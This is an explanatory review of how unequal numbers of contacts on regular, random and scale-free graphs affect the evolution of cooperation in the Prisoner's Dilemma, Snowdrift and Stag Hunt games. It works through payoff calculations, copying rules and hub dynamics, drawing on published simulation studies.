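# How unequal numbers of contacts affect the evolution of cooperation: regular, random and scale-free graphs compared

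## The game, the copying rule and the three kinds of graph

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population whose members copy whatever brings a higher payoff. In its simplest form, every member can meet every other. In evolutionary games on graphs, each player occupies a node, links join players who interact, and each player plays with and copies only its neighbours, the players it is linked to. Biologists, economists and physicists use these models mainly to study cooperation, particularly how it survives when a selfish alternative brings a higher payoff.

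A node's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In some graphs every node has the same degree, while in others a few nodes, called hubs, have a hundred times as many neighbours as the typical node. Simulations have linked this inequality to higher levels of cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) also reported, in *Cooperation in changing environments*, that on unequal graphs the level of cooperation can depend on whether the incentive to defect has been rising or falling. Both findings come from a small model made up of a game, a copying rule and a graph.

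### The game and its payoffs

Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The order of these four numbers determines which dilemma the players face.

| Game | Order of payoffs | What a self-interested player should do |
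|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect, whatever the other player does |
| Snowdrift (also Hawk–Dove or Chicken) | T > R > S > P | The opposite of what the other player does |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | The same as the other player does |

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, trace the three games to two tensions. In Snowdrift, players would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate with one (T > R). In the Stag Hunt, they would rather defect together than cooperate with a defector (P > S). Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, call these motives greed and fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, which is why it is the hardest case for cooperation. For example, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and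 P = 1, a defector earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector, but two defectors earn only 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each.

A simulation can fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary only T and S. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also set S = 0, which leaves a single parameter, the temptation T = b, with b greater than 1. This is the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, which lies on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma, where S is below P, and Snowdrift, where S is above P.

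Nobody earns anything from a defector, so a player with n cooperating neighbours earns n by cooperating and bn by defecting. Defecting still earns more whenever at least one neighbour cooperates. Against a defector, both choices earn nothing, so players have a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear of being exploited. This makes it a gentler test of cooperation than the full game. If b falls below 1, the greed motive also disappears and the game is no longer a dilemma.

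### The baseline: everyone meets everyone

To see what a graph contributes, one needs to know what happens without one. The standard reference is a very large population in which every player is equally likely to meet every other, and in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage in earnings. Let x be the fraction of cooperators. With R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT. The replicator equation, which describes this kind of growth, becomes

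dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x + (1 − x)S − xT].

The share of cooperators grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is negative for every mixture of the two strategies, so cooperators die out from any starting point that includes some defectors. In Snowdrift it is positive when cooperators are rare and negative when they are common, so the population settles where the two strategies earn the same, at x = S/(S + T − 1). With T = 1.8 and S = 0.2, that is 20 per cent cooperators. In the Stag Hunt the same formula gives an unstable balance point, which lies at one half when T = 0.8 and S = −0.2. A population that starts with more cooperators than that ends in full cooperation, and one that starts with fewer ends in full defection.

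For the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, the equation becomes dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x). Cooperation always declines, though ever more slowly as it nears zero, because defectors earn little when there are few cooperators to exploit. Full defection is the only stable outcome for any temptation b greater than 1. Any cooperation that survives in this game on a graph is therefore more than the baseline predicts.

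The baseline also holds for a finite population. Santos and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a complete graph, where every node is linked to every other, and got the familiar results for all three games.

### How players copy

Classical game theory had little use for copying, since perfectly rational players could work out the solution for themselves. Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that evolutionary game theory replaces these players with ones of limited reasoning who follow simple behavioural rules. Players can be less than perfectly rational in many ways, so modellers have to specify which rule they follow.

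Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues use the discrete replicator rule. In each round every player plays once with each neighbour and adds up what it earns. Player i then picks one neighbour j at random and compares their totals, P_i and P_j (the subscripts distinguish these totals from the punishment P). If j earned no more than i, nothing happens. If j earned more, i adopts j's strategy with probability

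(P_j − P_i) / (b · max(k_i, k_j)),

where k_i and k_j are the two degrees. All players update at the same moment, the totals go back to zero, and the next round begins. The denominator is the largest gap that could possibly arise between the two players: a defector surrounded by cooperators earns b times its degree, and the worst-placed player earns nothing. Dividing by it keeps the result between 0 and 1.

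As a side effect, this choice makes hubs less likely to copy a neighbour for a given difference in earnings. Suppose b = 1.5, a cooperator has earned 1, and one of its neighbours, a defector of degree 2, has earned 3. If the cooperator also has degree 2 and picks this neighbour, it copies the defector with probability 2/(1.5 × 2), or two thirds. If the cooperator is instead a hub of degree 20 with the same earnings, the probability drops to 2/(1.5 × 20), or one fifteenth. The hub is also less likely to pick this neighbour, 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 2. The chance that this defector converts the cooperator in a given round thus falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 300. Even if the hub's 19 defecting neighbours had all earned 3, it would switch in only about 6 per cent of rounds.

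Copying in the opposite direction is also slower. Suppose 12 of the hub's 20 neighbours cooperate, so that the hub earns 12, and the defector of degree 2 still earns 3. If the defector picks the hub, it copies the hub with probability 9/30, or 0.3. The hub will not copy any of its neighbours of degree 2, since none of them can earn more than 3. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues note that the denominator makes invasions from and to hubs slower than those between poorly connected nodes.

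The example uses accumulated payoff, the sum of a player's earnings over all its neighbours. Averaged payoff divides that sum by the player's degree. Luthi and colleagues point out that when all degrees are equal, the two differ only by a constant factor. When degrees vary widely, a hub can earn more than its neighbours just by having more contacts if payoffs are accumulated, but not if they are averaged.

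Three other copying rules recur in this literature:

- Under unconditional imitation, a player copies the highest earner in its neighbourhood, provided that neighbour earned more than the player did. Chance plays no part, so a given arrangement of strategies always leads to the same next arrangement unless two neighbours with different strategies tie for the highest earnings.
- Under the Fermi rule, a player picks a random neighbour j and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(P_j − P_i)]). The parameter β sets how much earnings matter: near zero the decision is almost a coin toss, at high values the better earner nearly always prevails, and in between players sometimes copy a neighbour who did worse.
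- Under death–birth updating, as *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* defines it, a randomly chosen player gives up its own strategy and takes over a neighbour's, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its fitness. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, give the rule two readings, one as a literal death after which neighbours compete for the empty site and one as social learning.

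One reason to treat the discrete replicator rule as the standard is that, in a large population where everyone meets everyone, it reproduces the replicator equation up to a change of time scale (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, *Evolutionary game theory*, 2009). If researchers keep this rule and replace the complete graph with another, they change only who meets whom. If they also switch to unconditional imitation, they could mistake an effect of the rule for an effect of the graph. Roca and colleagues found that the choice of rule generally doesn't affect the outcome on a complete graph but matters a great deal on other graphs.

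The timing of updates seems to matter less, at least in one comparison. Luthi and colleagues updated players one at a time in random order, and their conclusions held when they updated all players simultaneously.

### Three graphs with the same average degree

The three kinds of graph can have the same number of nodes and the same number of links, but they differ in how evenly the links are distributed among the nodes. The degree variance measures this unevenness. It is ⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩², where k is the number of links a node has and the angle brackets denote an average over all nodes.

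In a **random regular graph** every node has the same degree, so the variance is zero. You can build one with degree 4 by giving each node four loose ends and joining the ends in random pairs, rejecting any pairing that links a node to itself or duplicates a link. Square lattices are also regular, but on many of them a player's neighbours are also one another's neighbours, which has its own effects. Roca and colleagues therefore used both random regular graphs and lattices to separate the effect of spatial arrangement from that of having few neighbours.

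An **Erdős–Rényi graph** starts with N unconnected nodes and links each possible pair independently with the same small probability p. The average degree is p(N − 1), so an average of 4 among 120,000 nodes requires p of about 1 in 30,000. The degrees follow a nearly Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the variance is also about 4, whatever the size of the graph.

A **Barabási–Albert graph** starts as a small cluster of connected nodes and grows one node at a time. Each new node links to m existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to their current degree, so well-connected nodes tend to gain more links. The average degree approaches 2m, so m = 2 gives the required 4. For large graphs, the fraction of nodes with degree k tends to 2m(m + 1)/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], which is roughly proportional to 1/k³. This power law makes the graph scale-free. With m = 2, half of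 all nodes have only two neighbours, and a fifth have three.

The following figures are for an average degree of 4 and 120,000 nodes, the network size that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used.

| | Random regular | Erdős–Rényi | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest degree | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Typical largest degree | 4 | about 15 | several hundred |
| Nodes with 20 or more neighbours | none | almost never any | about 1,700 |
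| Degree variance | 0 | about 4 | about 56 to 58 |

The Barabási–Albert variance keeps rising as the graph grows. Each degree k contributes k² times its frequency to ⟨k²⟩. Under the power law, this contribution is about 2m(m + 1)/k for large k, and a sum of terms in 1/k grows logarithmically. The power law holds up to degrees of the order of √N, so ⟨k²⟩ grows as m(m + 1) ln N. Waclaw and Sokolov derive this growth and the accompanying constants in *Finite size effects in Barabási-Albert growing networks*. For m = 2, their exact values of ⟨k²⟩ correspond to a variance of about 18 at 200 nodes, 28 at 1,000 and 32 at 2,000. Their approximate formula gives values about 3 per cent above the exact ⟨k²⟩ at those sizes. At 120,000 nodes it gives ⟨k²⟩ ≈ 74 and hence a variance of 58, or about 56 if the same 3 per cent error persists.

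A quicker estimate that treats degree as continuous gives ⟨k²⟩ ≈ m² ln N and a variance of 31 at 120,000 nodes, which is too low by almost half. The error arises because the logarithm should be multiplied by m(m + 1), which is 6 here, instead of m², which is 4. *Finiteness and Fluctuations in Growing Networks* confirms the larger factor for m = 1, where the exact second moment per node grows as 2 ln N.

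These values are also averages over many graphs, and a single Barabási–Albert graph can differ noticeably from them. In *Are Barabási-Albert networks self-averaging?*, Stauffer and Aharony grew 100 networks at each of several sizes from a thousand to a million nodes. The degree of the largest hub varied from one network to the next by about as much as its average value, and the relative spread did not shrink in larger networks. One hub is enough to shift the variance. A node with 700 neighbours adds 700²/120,000, or about 4, to ⟨k²⟩, as much as the entire variance of the Erdős–Rényi graph, and a node with 1,400 adds about 16.

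The three graphs differ in more than degree variance. Santos and colleagues note that growth leaves the oldest nodes of a Barabási–Albert graph both highly connected and linked to one another. A difference in cooperation between this graph and the other two could therefore come from the unequal degrees, the links between hubs, or both.

### States that imitation cannot leave

Under all the copying rules above, a player can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already uses. Once everyone cooperates, there is no defector to copy, so everyone keeps cooperating however the temptation later changes. The same holds once everyone defects. These two uniform populations are the absorbing states.

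In a finite population, chance can lead to everyone cooperating or everyone defecting even when the game favours a mixture, but this may take extremely long. For Snowdrift with everyone meeting everyone, Roca and colleagues show that the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of players when each plays many games between updates. Until then, the population stays close to the mixture the replicator equation predicts. A steady level of cooperation in a simulation is often this long-lived intermediate state rather than a final one.

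The graph also affects how soon chance alone makes the population uniform. *Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks* (Vazquez and Eguíluz, 2008) derives this time for the voter model, in which a node copies a random neighbour and there are no payoffs. For an average degree of 4, the characteristic time to reach uniformity is 24N/⟨k²⟩ rounds, where each node updates once per round on average. With 120,000 nodes, that is 180,000 rounds on a random regular graph, 144,000 on an Erdős–Rényi graph and roughly 39,000 on a Barabási–Albert graph. These results show that unequal degrees by themselves can bring a population to an absorbing state sooner, but the times do not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because payoffs would change them, perhaps drastically.

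A simulation that varies b to track how cooperation falls and recovers must avoid both absorbing states, because a population that reaches one will not respond to later changes in b. To do this, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used networks of more than 100,000 nodes, because random fluctuations in the level of cooperation shrink with the square root of the population's size. At 120,000 nodes, a cooperation level of one in a thousand still means 120 cooperators, enough for cooperation to have a chance of spreading again.

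## How much cooperation each kind of graph sustains

The simplest way to compare the three graphs is to keep the payoffs fixed. Cooperators and defectors start at random positions, players copy one another until the share of cooperators settles, and the researcher records that share. Most of these studies use accumulated payoffs and the discrete replicator rule. Under those conditions, the scale-free graph, which has the most unequal numbers of contacts, usually ends with the most cooperators, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the game.

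### From a complete graph to a Barabási–Albert graph

In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported that cooperation dominates on Barabási–Albert graphs in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma across temptations from 1 to 2. A well-mixed population ends in full defection over the same range. In a 2006 paper with Rodrigues, they found the same dominance of cooperation on graphs of only about a hundred players.

Santos and colleagues extended the comparison to all three dilemmas. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, on graphs of 10,000 nodes with an average degree of 4. Half the players cooperated at the start. They ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds, then averaged the cooperation level over the next 1,000 rounds and over 100 runs, ten on each of ten graphs.

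Besides the complete graph, they used three graphs with unequal degrees. The least unequal was a "single-scale" random graph, similar to an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which most degrees are close to the average. The other two were the Barabási–Albert graph and a version of it randomised by repeatedly picking two links and exchanging their ends. This leaves every node's degree unchanged but removes any tendency of hubs to link to one another.

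| Graph | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Cooperators and defectors coexist | Cooperators win only if S > T − 1 | Cooperators die out |
| Single-scale | Defectors outweigh cooperators only at high T | Cooperators hold out somewhat beyond that limit | Cooperators survive for some payoffs |
| Randomised scale-free | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive well beyond the limit | Cooperators survive for more payoffs |
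| Barabási–Albert | Defectors die out at every T | Defectors die out where the two had coexisted | Cooperators survive at still lower S |

The last two graphs have the same degree distribution, so the difference in cooperation between them comes from the pattern of links, particularly the links between hubs. Cooperators still dominate across the whole range of the Snowdrift game on the randomised graph, so unequal degrees promote cooperation considerably even without that pattern.

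The findings held for populations of 100 to 100,000 players, although chance made the results erratic in the smallest populations. They also held when players updated their strategies one at a time, and when the copying probability was some other increasing function of the difference in earnings.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement over the complete graph comes from unequal degrees. On a single-scale graph with an average degree of 4, players have unequal numbers of neighbours, but they also have very few and meet the same ones every round, which could affect cooperation too. The main maps don't include graphs on which everyone has the same small number of neighbours. Results for those graphs are in the paper's supporting information.

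### Random regular graphs as the baseline

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, made a similar criticism of an earlier study that had compared lattices only with a well-mixed population. They added random regular graphs as a baseline for lattices, and these can also be a baseline for graphs with unequal degrees.

They also summarized each game with a single number, the share of cooperators once it settles, averaged over all values of the payoffs S and T that define the game. S runs from −1 to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt and from 0 to 1 in Snowdrift. T runs from 0 to 1 in the Stag Hunt and from 1 to 2 in the other two.

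The replicator equation gives the average level of cooperation in a well-mixed population that starts half cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the average is 0. In Snowdrift it is one half, because S and T − 1 both range evenly from 0 to 1 and equilibrium shares above and below one half cancel out. In the Stag Hunt it is also one half, because cooperation wins when S > T − 1, which is true of half the payoffs. The Stag Hunt average depends on the starting share of cooperators, and would be one quarter if a third of the players cooperated initially and three quarters if two thirds did.

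Roca and colleagues found that cooperation on random regular graphs with the replicator rule differed only slightly from cooperation in a well-mixed population. Cooperation rose in the Stag Hunt, fell in Snowdrift, and survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma only for a narrow range of payoffs. All these effects weakened as the degree increased from 4 to 8. Because having few neighbours has these effects even when degrees are equal, comparing a graph of unequal degrees with the complete graph will somewhat understate the benefit of unequal degrees in Snowdrift and overstate it in the Stag Hunt.

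They then compared random regular, Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs, each with 10,000 players and an average degree of 8. Half the players cooperated at the start. Runs lasted 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 1,000 rounds of each of 100 runs. The degree variance is 0 for the random regular graph, 8 for the Erdős–Rényi graph and on the order of 100 for the Barabási–Albert graph.

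Cooperation in Snowdrift rose clearly as the degrees became more unequal. It rose less in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Roca and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a second type of scale-free graph, and the increase in Snowdrift also occurred at other average degrees.

On the Barabási–Albert graphs of Santos and colleagues, cooperators eliminated defectors throughout Snowdrift, which corresponds to an average cooperation level of 1, twice the well-mixed value. The two groups therefore agree about Snowdrift. They appear to conflict on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one found that cooperators dominate at every temptation value and the other found a modest gain in cooperation.

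### A line of games and a whole region of games

Much of this conflict arises because the results cover different payoffs. The weak Prisoner's Dilemma has S = 0, so it occupies only the upper edge of the region that Roca and colleagues averaged over. For example, everyone on a graph might cooperate when S is above −0.2 and nobody when it is lower, whatever the temptation. A study of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma would then find full cooperation at every b from 1 to 2, but average cooperation over the whole game would be only 0.2.

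Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* that "promotion of cooperation" can refer to a particular line of games, one entire game or all of them together. Their example is a square lattice with eight neighbours per player. Hauert and Doebeli had studied it in 2004 along a single line through Snowdrift, where T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, and concluded that spatial structure can inhibit cooperation. Roca and colleagues reproduced that result, but with the same lattice and copying rule they also found a large increase in cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

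The maps of Santos and colleagues show that the benefit of unequal degrees is limited. On scale-free graphs, a high temptation T does little damage to cooperation, but a negative S remains a serious obstacle. When S is plotted against T, the border between survival and extinction of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma is nearly horizontal.

A rough calculation gives a border of this shape. If half of every player's neighbours defect, a cooperator with k neighbours earns k(1 + S)/2 and a defector with k neighbours earns kT/2. When the two have the same degree, the cooperator earns more only if S > T − 1, which never happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the cooperator instead has 20 neighbours and the defector has 4, the cooperator earns 10 + 10S and the defector earns 2T, so the cooperator earns more whenever S > T/5 − 1. This limit rises from −0.8 at T = 1 to −0.6 at T = 2.

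Doubling the temptation thus hardly changes the limit, because the defector has few neighbours to exploit. Lowering S is far more damaging, because the hub receives S from each of its ten defecting neighbours. Its earnings fall from 10 at S = 0 to 5 at S = −0.5 and to zero at S = −1. The calculation describes one moment, not the final outcome. A defecting hub would earn even more, but only until its neighbours copied it.

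Roca and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage of hubs to S. When S is positive, a cooperator gains from every additional neighbour, whatever that neighbour does. They argue that this is why unequal degrees mainly help cooperation in Snowdrift. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma S is zero, but a cooperating hub still earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and loses nothing to defectors, so it keeps most of its advantage.

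That advantage persists when S is slightly negative, which Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues note makes no qualitative difference in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007). The 2005 result is therefore a fair guide to the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and games very close to it, but a poor guide to the Prisoner's Dilemma in general.

The difference in average degree may account for some of the remaining gap. Santos and colleagues gave players four neighbours on average, and Roca and colleagues gave them eight in their main comparison. On random regular graphs, at least, the graph's small benefit to cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

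### Graphs between Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert

Poncela and colleagues examined whether cooperation increases gradually as numbers of contacts become more unequal or jumps at some point, which a comparison of three graphs can't show. They used the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on a series of graphs that runs from Erdős–Rényi to Barabási–Albert. Each graph had 2,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, and half the players cooperated at the start.

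The method for building the intermediate graphs comes from Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno's *From Scale-free to Erdos-Renyi Networks* (2006). Each new link goes either to a node chosen uniformly at random or to one chosen with probability proportional to its degree, and a single parameter sets how often each happens. Uniform choice alone produces Erdős–Rényi graphs, and degree-proportional choice alone produces Barabási–Albert graphs. In Poncela and colleagues' paper, the parameter runs in opposite directions in the model description and the figures, so it is safer to identify the graphs by name than by parameter value.

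Each population ran for at least 10,000 rounds and was then measured for another 10,000. The results were averaged over at least 1,000 combinations of graph and starting arrangement. The closer a graph was to the Barabási–Albert end, the more cooperation it sustained, and the increase was smooth.

This result covers a limited range of inequality. With 2,000 nodes, the degree variance runs only from about 4 to 32 along the series, compared with the 56 to 58 expected at 120,000 nodes. A sharper change could still appear in larger graphs. According to Poncela and colleagues, the intermediate graphs' degree distributions fall off faster than 1/k³, so their variance stays finite however large the graphs grow, unlike that of a Barabási–Albert graph.

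They simulated populations of up to 10,000 and found no qualitative differences, though larger graphs with the same average degree sustained more cooperation. They attributed this to the higher degree of the biggest hubs.

The series also does not isolate the effect of degree variance. Preferential linking creates hubs, but it also affects which nodes those hubs link to, and the randomised graphs of Santos and colleagues show that this second effect matters. Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno also found that the transition between the two kinds of graph can be smooth or more abrupt, depending on how the two kinds of linking interact, so equal steps in the parameter need not produce equal steps in variance. The simulations therefore show that cooperation rises steadily along this series, but they do not give a formula relating cooperation to variance.

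Unequal numbers of contacts can affect cooperation differently in other games. In public goods games, where players contribute to a shared pot, *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) reports that greater inequality helps cooperation slightly at first and then hinders it.

### How much the starting share matters

The studies above mostly start with half the players cooperating. Poncela and colleagues varied this share on Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs of 4,000 nodes. On both, final cooperation generally rose with the initial share of cooperators, then levelled off well before that share reached 100%. It levelled off at a smaller initial share when the temptation to defect was lower.

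On Erdős–Rényi graphs at higher temptations, cooperation survived only if the initial share of cooperators exceeded a threshold that depended on b. Barabási–Albert graphs had no such threshold, and some cooperation survived even from a small initial share at every b where the two strategies could coexist. A comparison that started with few cooperators could therefore show a larger difference between the graphs than one that started with half.

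Above the threshold, however, the starting share affected the final level on the Erdős–Rényi graph mainly at high temptations, where cooperation was already dying out. On the Barabási–Albert graph, it affected the level at every temptation, and the plateau still sloped slightly upwards. The Barabási–Albert graph, the more unequal of the two, sustains more cooperation, but the exact amount depends more on the starting share.

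Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, offer a possible reason. Players in their simulations face a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour, but the population behaves as if it were playing a different game. On graphs with equal degrees, cooperators and defectors tend to coexist, as in Snowdrift. When degrees are unequal, the population tends to coordinate on one strategy, as in the Stag Hunt, where the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators.

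This fits the greater sensitivity of the Barabási–Albert graph, but not the absence of a threshold, since a Stag Hunt has one. Averaging could explain the mismatch, because if the threshold varied between graphs or starting arrangements, an average over a thousand of them would rise gradually from zero.

### From equal degrees to slightly unequal ones

Poncela and colleagues begin their series of graphs with the Erdős–Rényi graph, whose degrees already vary somewhat. They remark that even this small variation clearly raises cooperation above the level on random regular graphs. As evidence they cite Durán and Mulet's *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs* (2005), which compared random regular graphs with random graphs whose degrees follow a Poisson distribution.

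Durán and Mulet also used the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with accumulated payoffs, but their players followed unconditional imitation. A cooperator with s₁ cooperating neighbours and a defector with s₀ earn the same when the temptation b equals s₁/s₀. Under unconditional imitation, the level of cooperation on a random regular graph can therefore change only at these ratios of small whole numbers. For degree 4, the ratios between 1 and 2 are 4/3 and 3/2, and the simulated level of cooperation jumps at exactly those values of b. For degree 5, it jumps at 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 5/3.

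On graphs with Poisson degrees, nodes with many neighbours add many more ratios. Larger graphs contain higher degrees and so have more jumps, and in an infinitely large graph cooperation declines continuously with the temptation b. The share of cooperators also keeps fluctuating over time at every value of b, whereas on random regular graphs it often settles to a fixed value.

In Durán and Mulet's direct comparison, at an average degree of 6, the Poisson graph had more cooperation at every temptation b. They attribute this to cooperators with unusually many neighbours, who can keep cooperating at high temptations. A cooperator with 12 cooperating neighbours earns 12. A neighbouring defector of degree 6 earns at most 6b, which is below 12 for any b under 2, so the cooperator will never copy it. If every node has degree 6, a cooperator earns at most 6, and a defector with five cooperating neighbours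 earns more than that once b exceeds 1.2.

This is good evidence about unconditional imitation, but Poncela and colleagues use the discrete replicator rule, and the two rules give different results even on random regular graphs. Durán and Mulet show that under unconditional imitation, defectors cannot take over a random regular graph of degree 2 or more if the temptation is below 2. Under the replicator rule, such graphs barely help cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ranking of the graphs can also depend on the rule. When Roca and colleagues used unconditional imitation, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma seemed highest on Erdős–Rényi graphs rather than Barabási–Albert ones.

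For the replicator rule, the better evidence is their own comparison of the three graphs at an average degree of 8. Cooperation increases with degree variance in that comparison, which agrees in direction with the remark by Poncela and colleagues, but the increase is clearest in Snowdrift and weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, the lead of Barabási–Albert graphs over the other two is therefore more certain than the size of the increase from random regular to Erdős–Rényi graphs.

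## How well-connected cooperators spread cooperation, and why links between hubs matter

A hub has an advantage over its neighbours because it plays many games, which makes its accumulated payoff high, and because many neighbours may pick it for comparison. This is true whether the hub cooperates or defects, so either strategy spreads easily from a hub. But as *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* explains, a cooperating hub earns more when its neighbours copy it, while a defecting hub earns less because it has fewer cooperators left to exploit.

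### Two hubs, one cooperating and one defecting

Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub share a link, and each also has 50 low-degree neighbours, half of whom cooperate. With b = 1.5, the defecting hub earns 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 from its low-degree neighbours, and the cooperating hub earns 25. The link between the hubs earns the defecting hub another 1.5, for a total of 39, and earns the cooperating hub nothing.

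The defecting hub's lead disappears quickly. Suppose that each low-degree neighbour has just one other link, to a cooperator elsewhere in the graph. A cooperator next to the defecting hub then earns 1. It picks the hub half the time, and under the discrete replicator rule it then copies the hub with probability (39 − 1)/(1.5 × 51), or about 0.5. About a quarter of these cooperators start defecting in the first round. A defector next to the cooperating hub earns 3. It also picks the hub half the time, and then copies it with probability (25 − 3)/76.5, or about 0.29, so about one in seven of these defectors start cooperating.

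The table follows the average incomes, leaving out any copying from players elsewhere in the graph.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Once all low-degree neighbours have copied their hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub earns | 25 | about 29 | about 32 | 50 |
| Defecting hub earns | 39 | about 30 | about 24 | 1.5 |

The more the defecting hub earns, the faster its neighbours copy it and become defectors, and the faster its income falls. The cooperating hub won't copy its low-degree neighbours, which all earn far less, so it can switch to defection only by copying the defecting hub, and only while it earns less than that hub. In the first round, it has a 1 in 51 chance of picking the defecting hub and then copies it with probability 14/76.5, so the overall risk is about 1 in 280.

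The defecting hub takes much longer to switch. It picks the cooperating hub only 1 time in 51 and, once its income has fallen to 1.5, copies it with probability 48.5/76.5. Its chance of switching is then about 1 in 80 per round.

Converting a defecting hub also requires its link to the other hub. A neighbour with only two links earns at most 1 by cooperating, because it gets nothing from the defecting hub, while the hub earns 1.5 from that neighbour alone. The hub will therefore never copy it. Only a cooperator that earns a lot from its other neighbours can convert a defecting hub, and this is usually another hub.

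A hub that switches to cooperation doesn't immediately convert its neighbours. If all 50 still defect, the hub earns only 1, from the other hub, while each of the 50 earns at least 1.5 by exploiting it. None of them will copy the hub, and it could even copy one of them and return to defecting. The first few cooperators among them have to come from the rest of the graph. With three, the hub earns 4, more than the 3 that a defector with two links can earn, and cooperation begins to spread.

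Szabó and Fáth describe a simulation with a simple form of this outside influence. Each hub has 49 low-degree neighbours, b is 1.5, and the low-degree players also adopt strategies from one another at random with probability 0.1. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cooperation rises around the cooperating hub and falls around the defecting one, until the cooperating hub is the highest earner. For this to happen, the hubs need many neighbours, though not exactly the same number, and the outside influence must not be too strong.

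The mechanism also relies on accumulated payoffs, on players who copy higher earners, and on at least one hub cooperating at the start. Two defecting hubs would both lose their income, but neither would have a successful cooperator to copy.

### The dipole model: two hubs without a link

On a scale-free graph, two opposing hubs may share many neighbours without being linked to each other. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008) analysed this case exactly in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*.

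In a star, one central node links to all the others and there are no other links. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b between 1 and 2, a star always ends in full cooperation if the centre and at least two outer nodes cooperate at the start. Otherwise it ends in full defection. If the centre defects, adding links between the outer nodes doesn't help cooperators, because the centre always earns more than any outer cooperator. It therefore never switches, and the others eventually copy it.

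The dipole model has two such centres, and four parts in all:

- a defecting hub, which links to every node in a middle group and to nothing else
- a cooperating hub, which also links to every node in the middle group
- a reserve of cooperators, whose only links are to the cooperating hub and to one another
- the middle group, whose members may have any pattern of links among themselves

If the reserve is large enough, neither hub ever changes strategy. The proof is simplest with S = 0. A cooperator in the middle group with m cooperating neighbours in that group earns m + 1, including 1 from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub plays against this cooperator and all m of those neighbours, so it earns at least b(m + 1). This is more than any cooperator it could copy earns, so it never stops defecting.

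Members of the reserve have no defectors to copy, and the cooperating hub can only copy defectors in the middle group. If nobody in the middle group has more than k neighbours within it, a defector there earns at most b(k + 1). With more than b(k + 1) cooperators in the reserve, the cooperating hub always earns more than that, even if the entire middle group defects. For b = 1.5 and k = 4, the limit is 7.5, so eight cooperators are enough, however large the middle group is.

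Players in the middle group can copy either hub at any time, so they keep switching. The population never reaches an absorbing state, and it has exactly one long-run probability distribution over arrangements of strategies. Unlike in the earlier example, the defecting hub can't run out of cooperators to exploit, because the cooperating hub keeps converting players in the neighbourhood they share.

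The level of cooperation in the middle group depends on the links between its members. If there are none, and the reserve is relatively small, the share of cooperators settles at about 1/(b + 1), or 40 per cent at b = 1.5. If every member is linked to every other, the hubs' influence vanishes as the group grows, and the replicator equation applies again.

In the most informative case, which lies between these two, Floría and colleagues simulated a middle group of 4,000 players who formed a random regular graph of degree 4. They compared the results with a mean-field calculation, which assumes that every player's neighbourhood contains the same share of cooperators as the whole group. Under this assumption, contacts within the group always favour defection. For example, if the share is 10 per cent and b is 1.5, a player earns 1.4 by cooperating and 2.1 by defecting. The calculation therefore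 predicts that cooperation declines smoothly as b rises.

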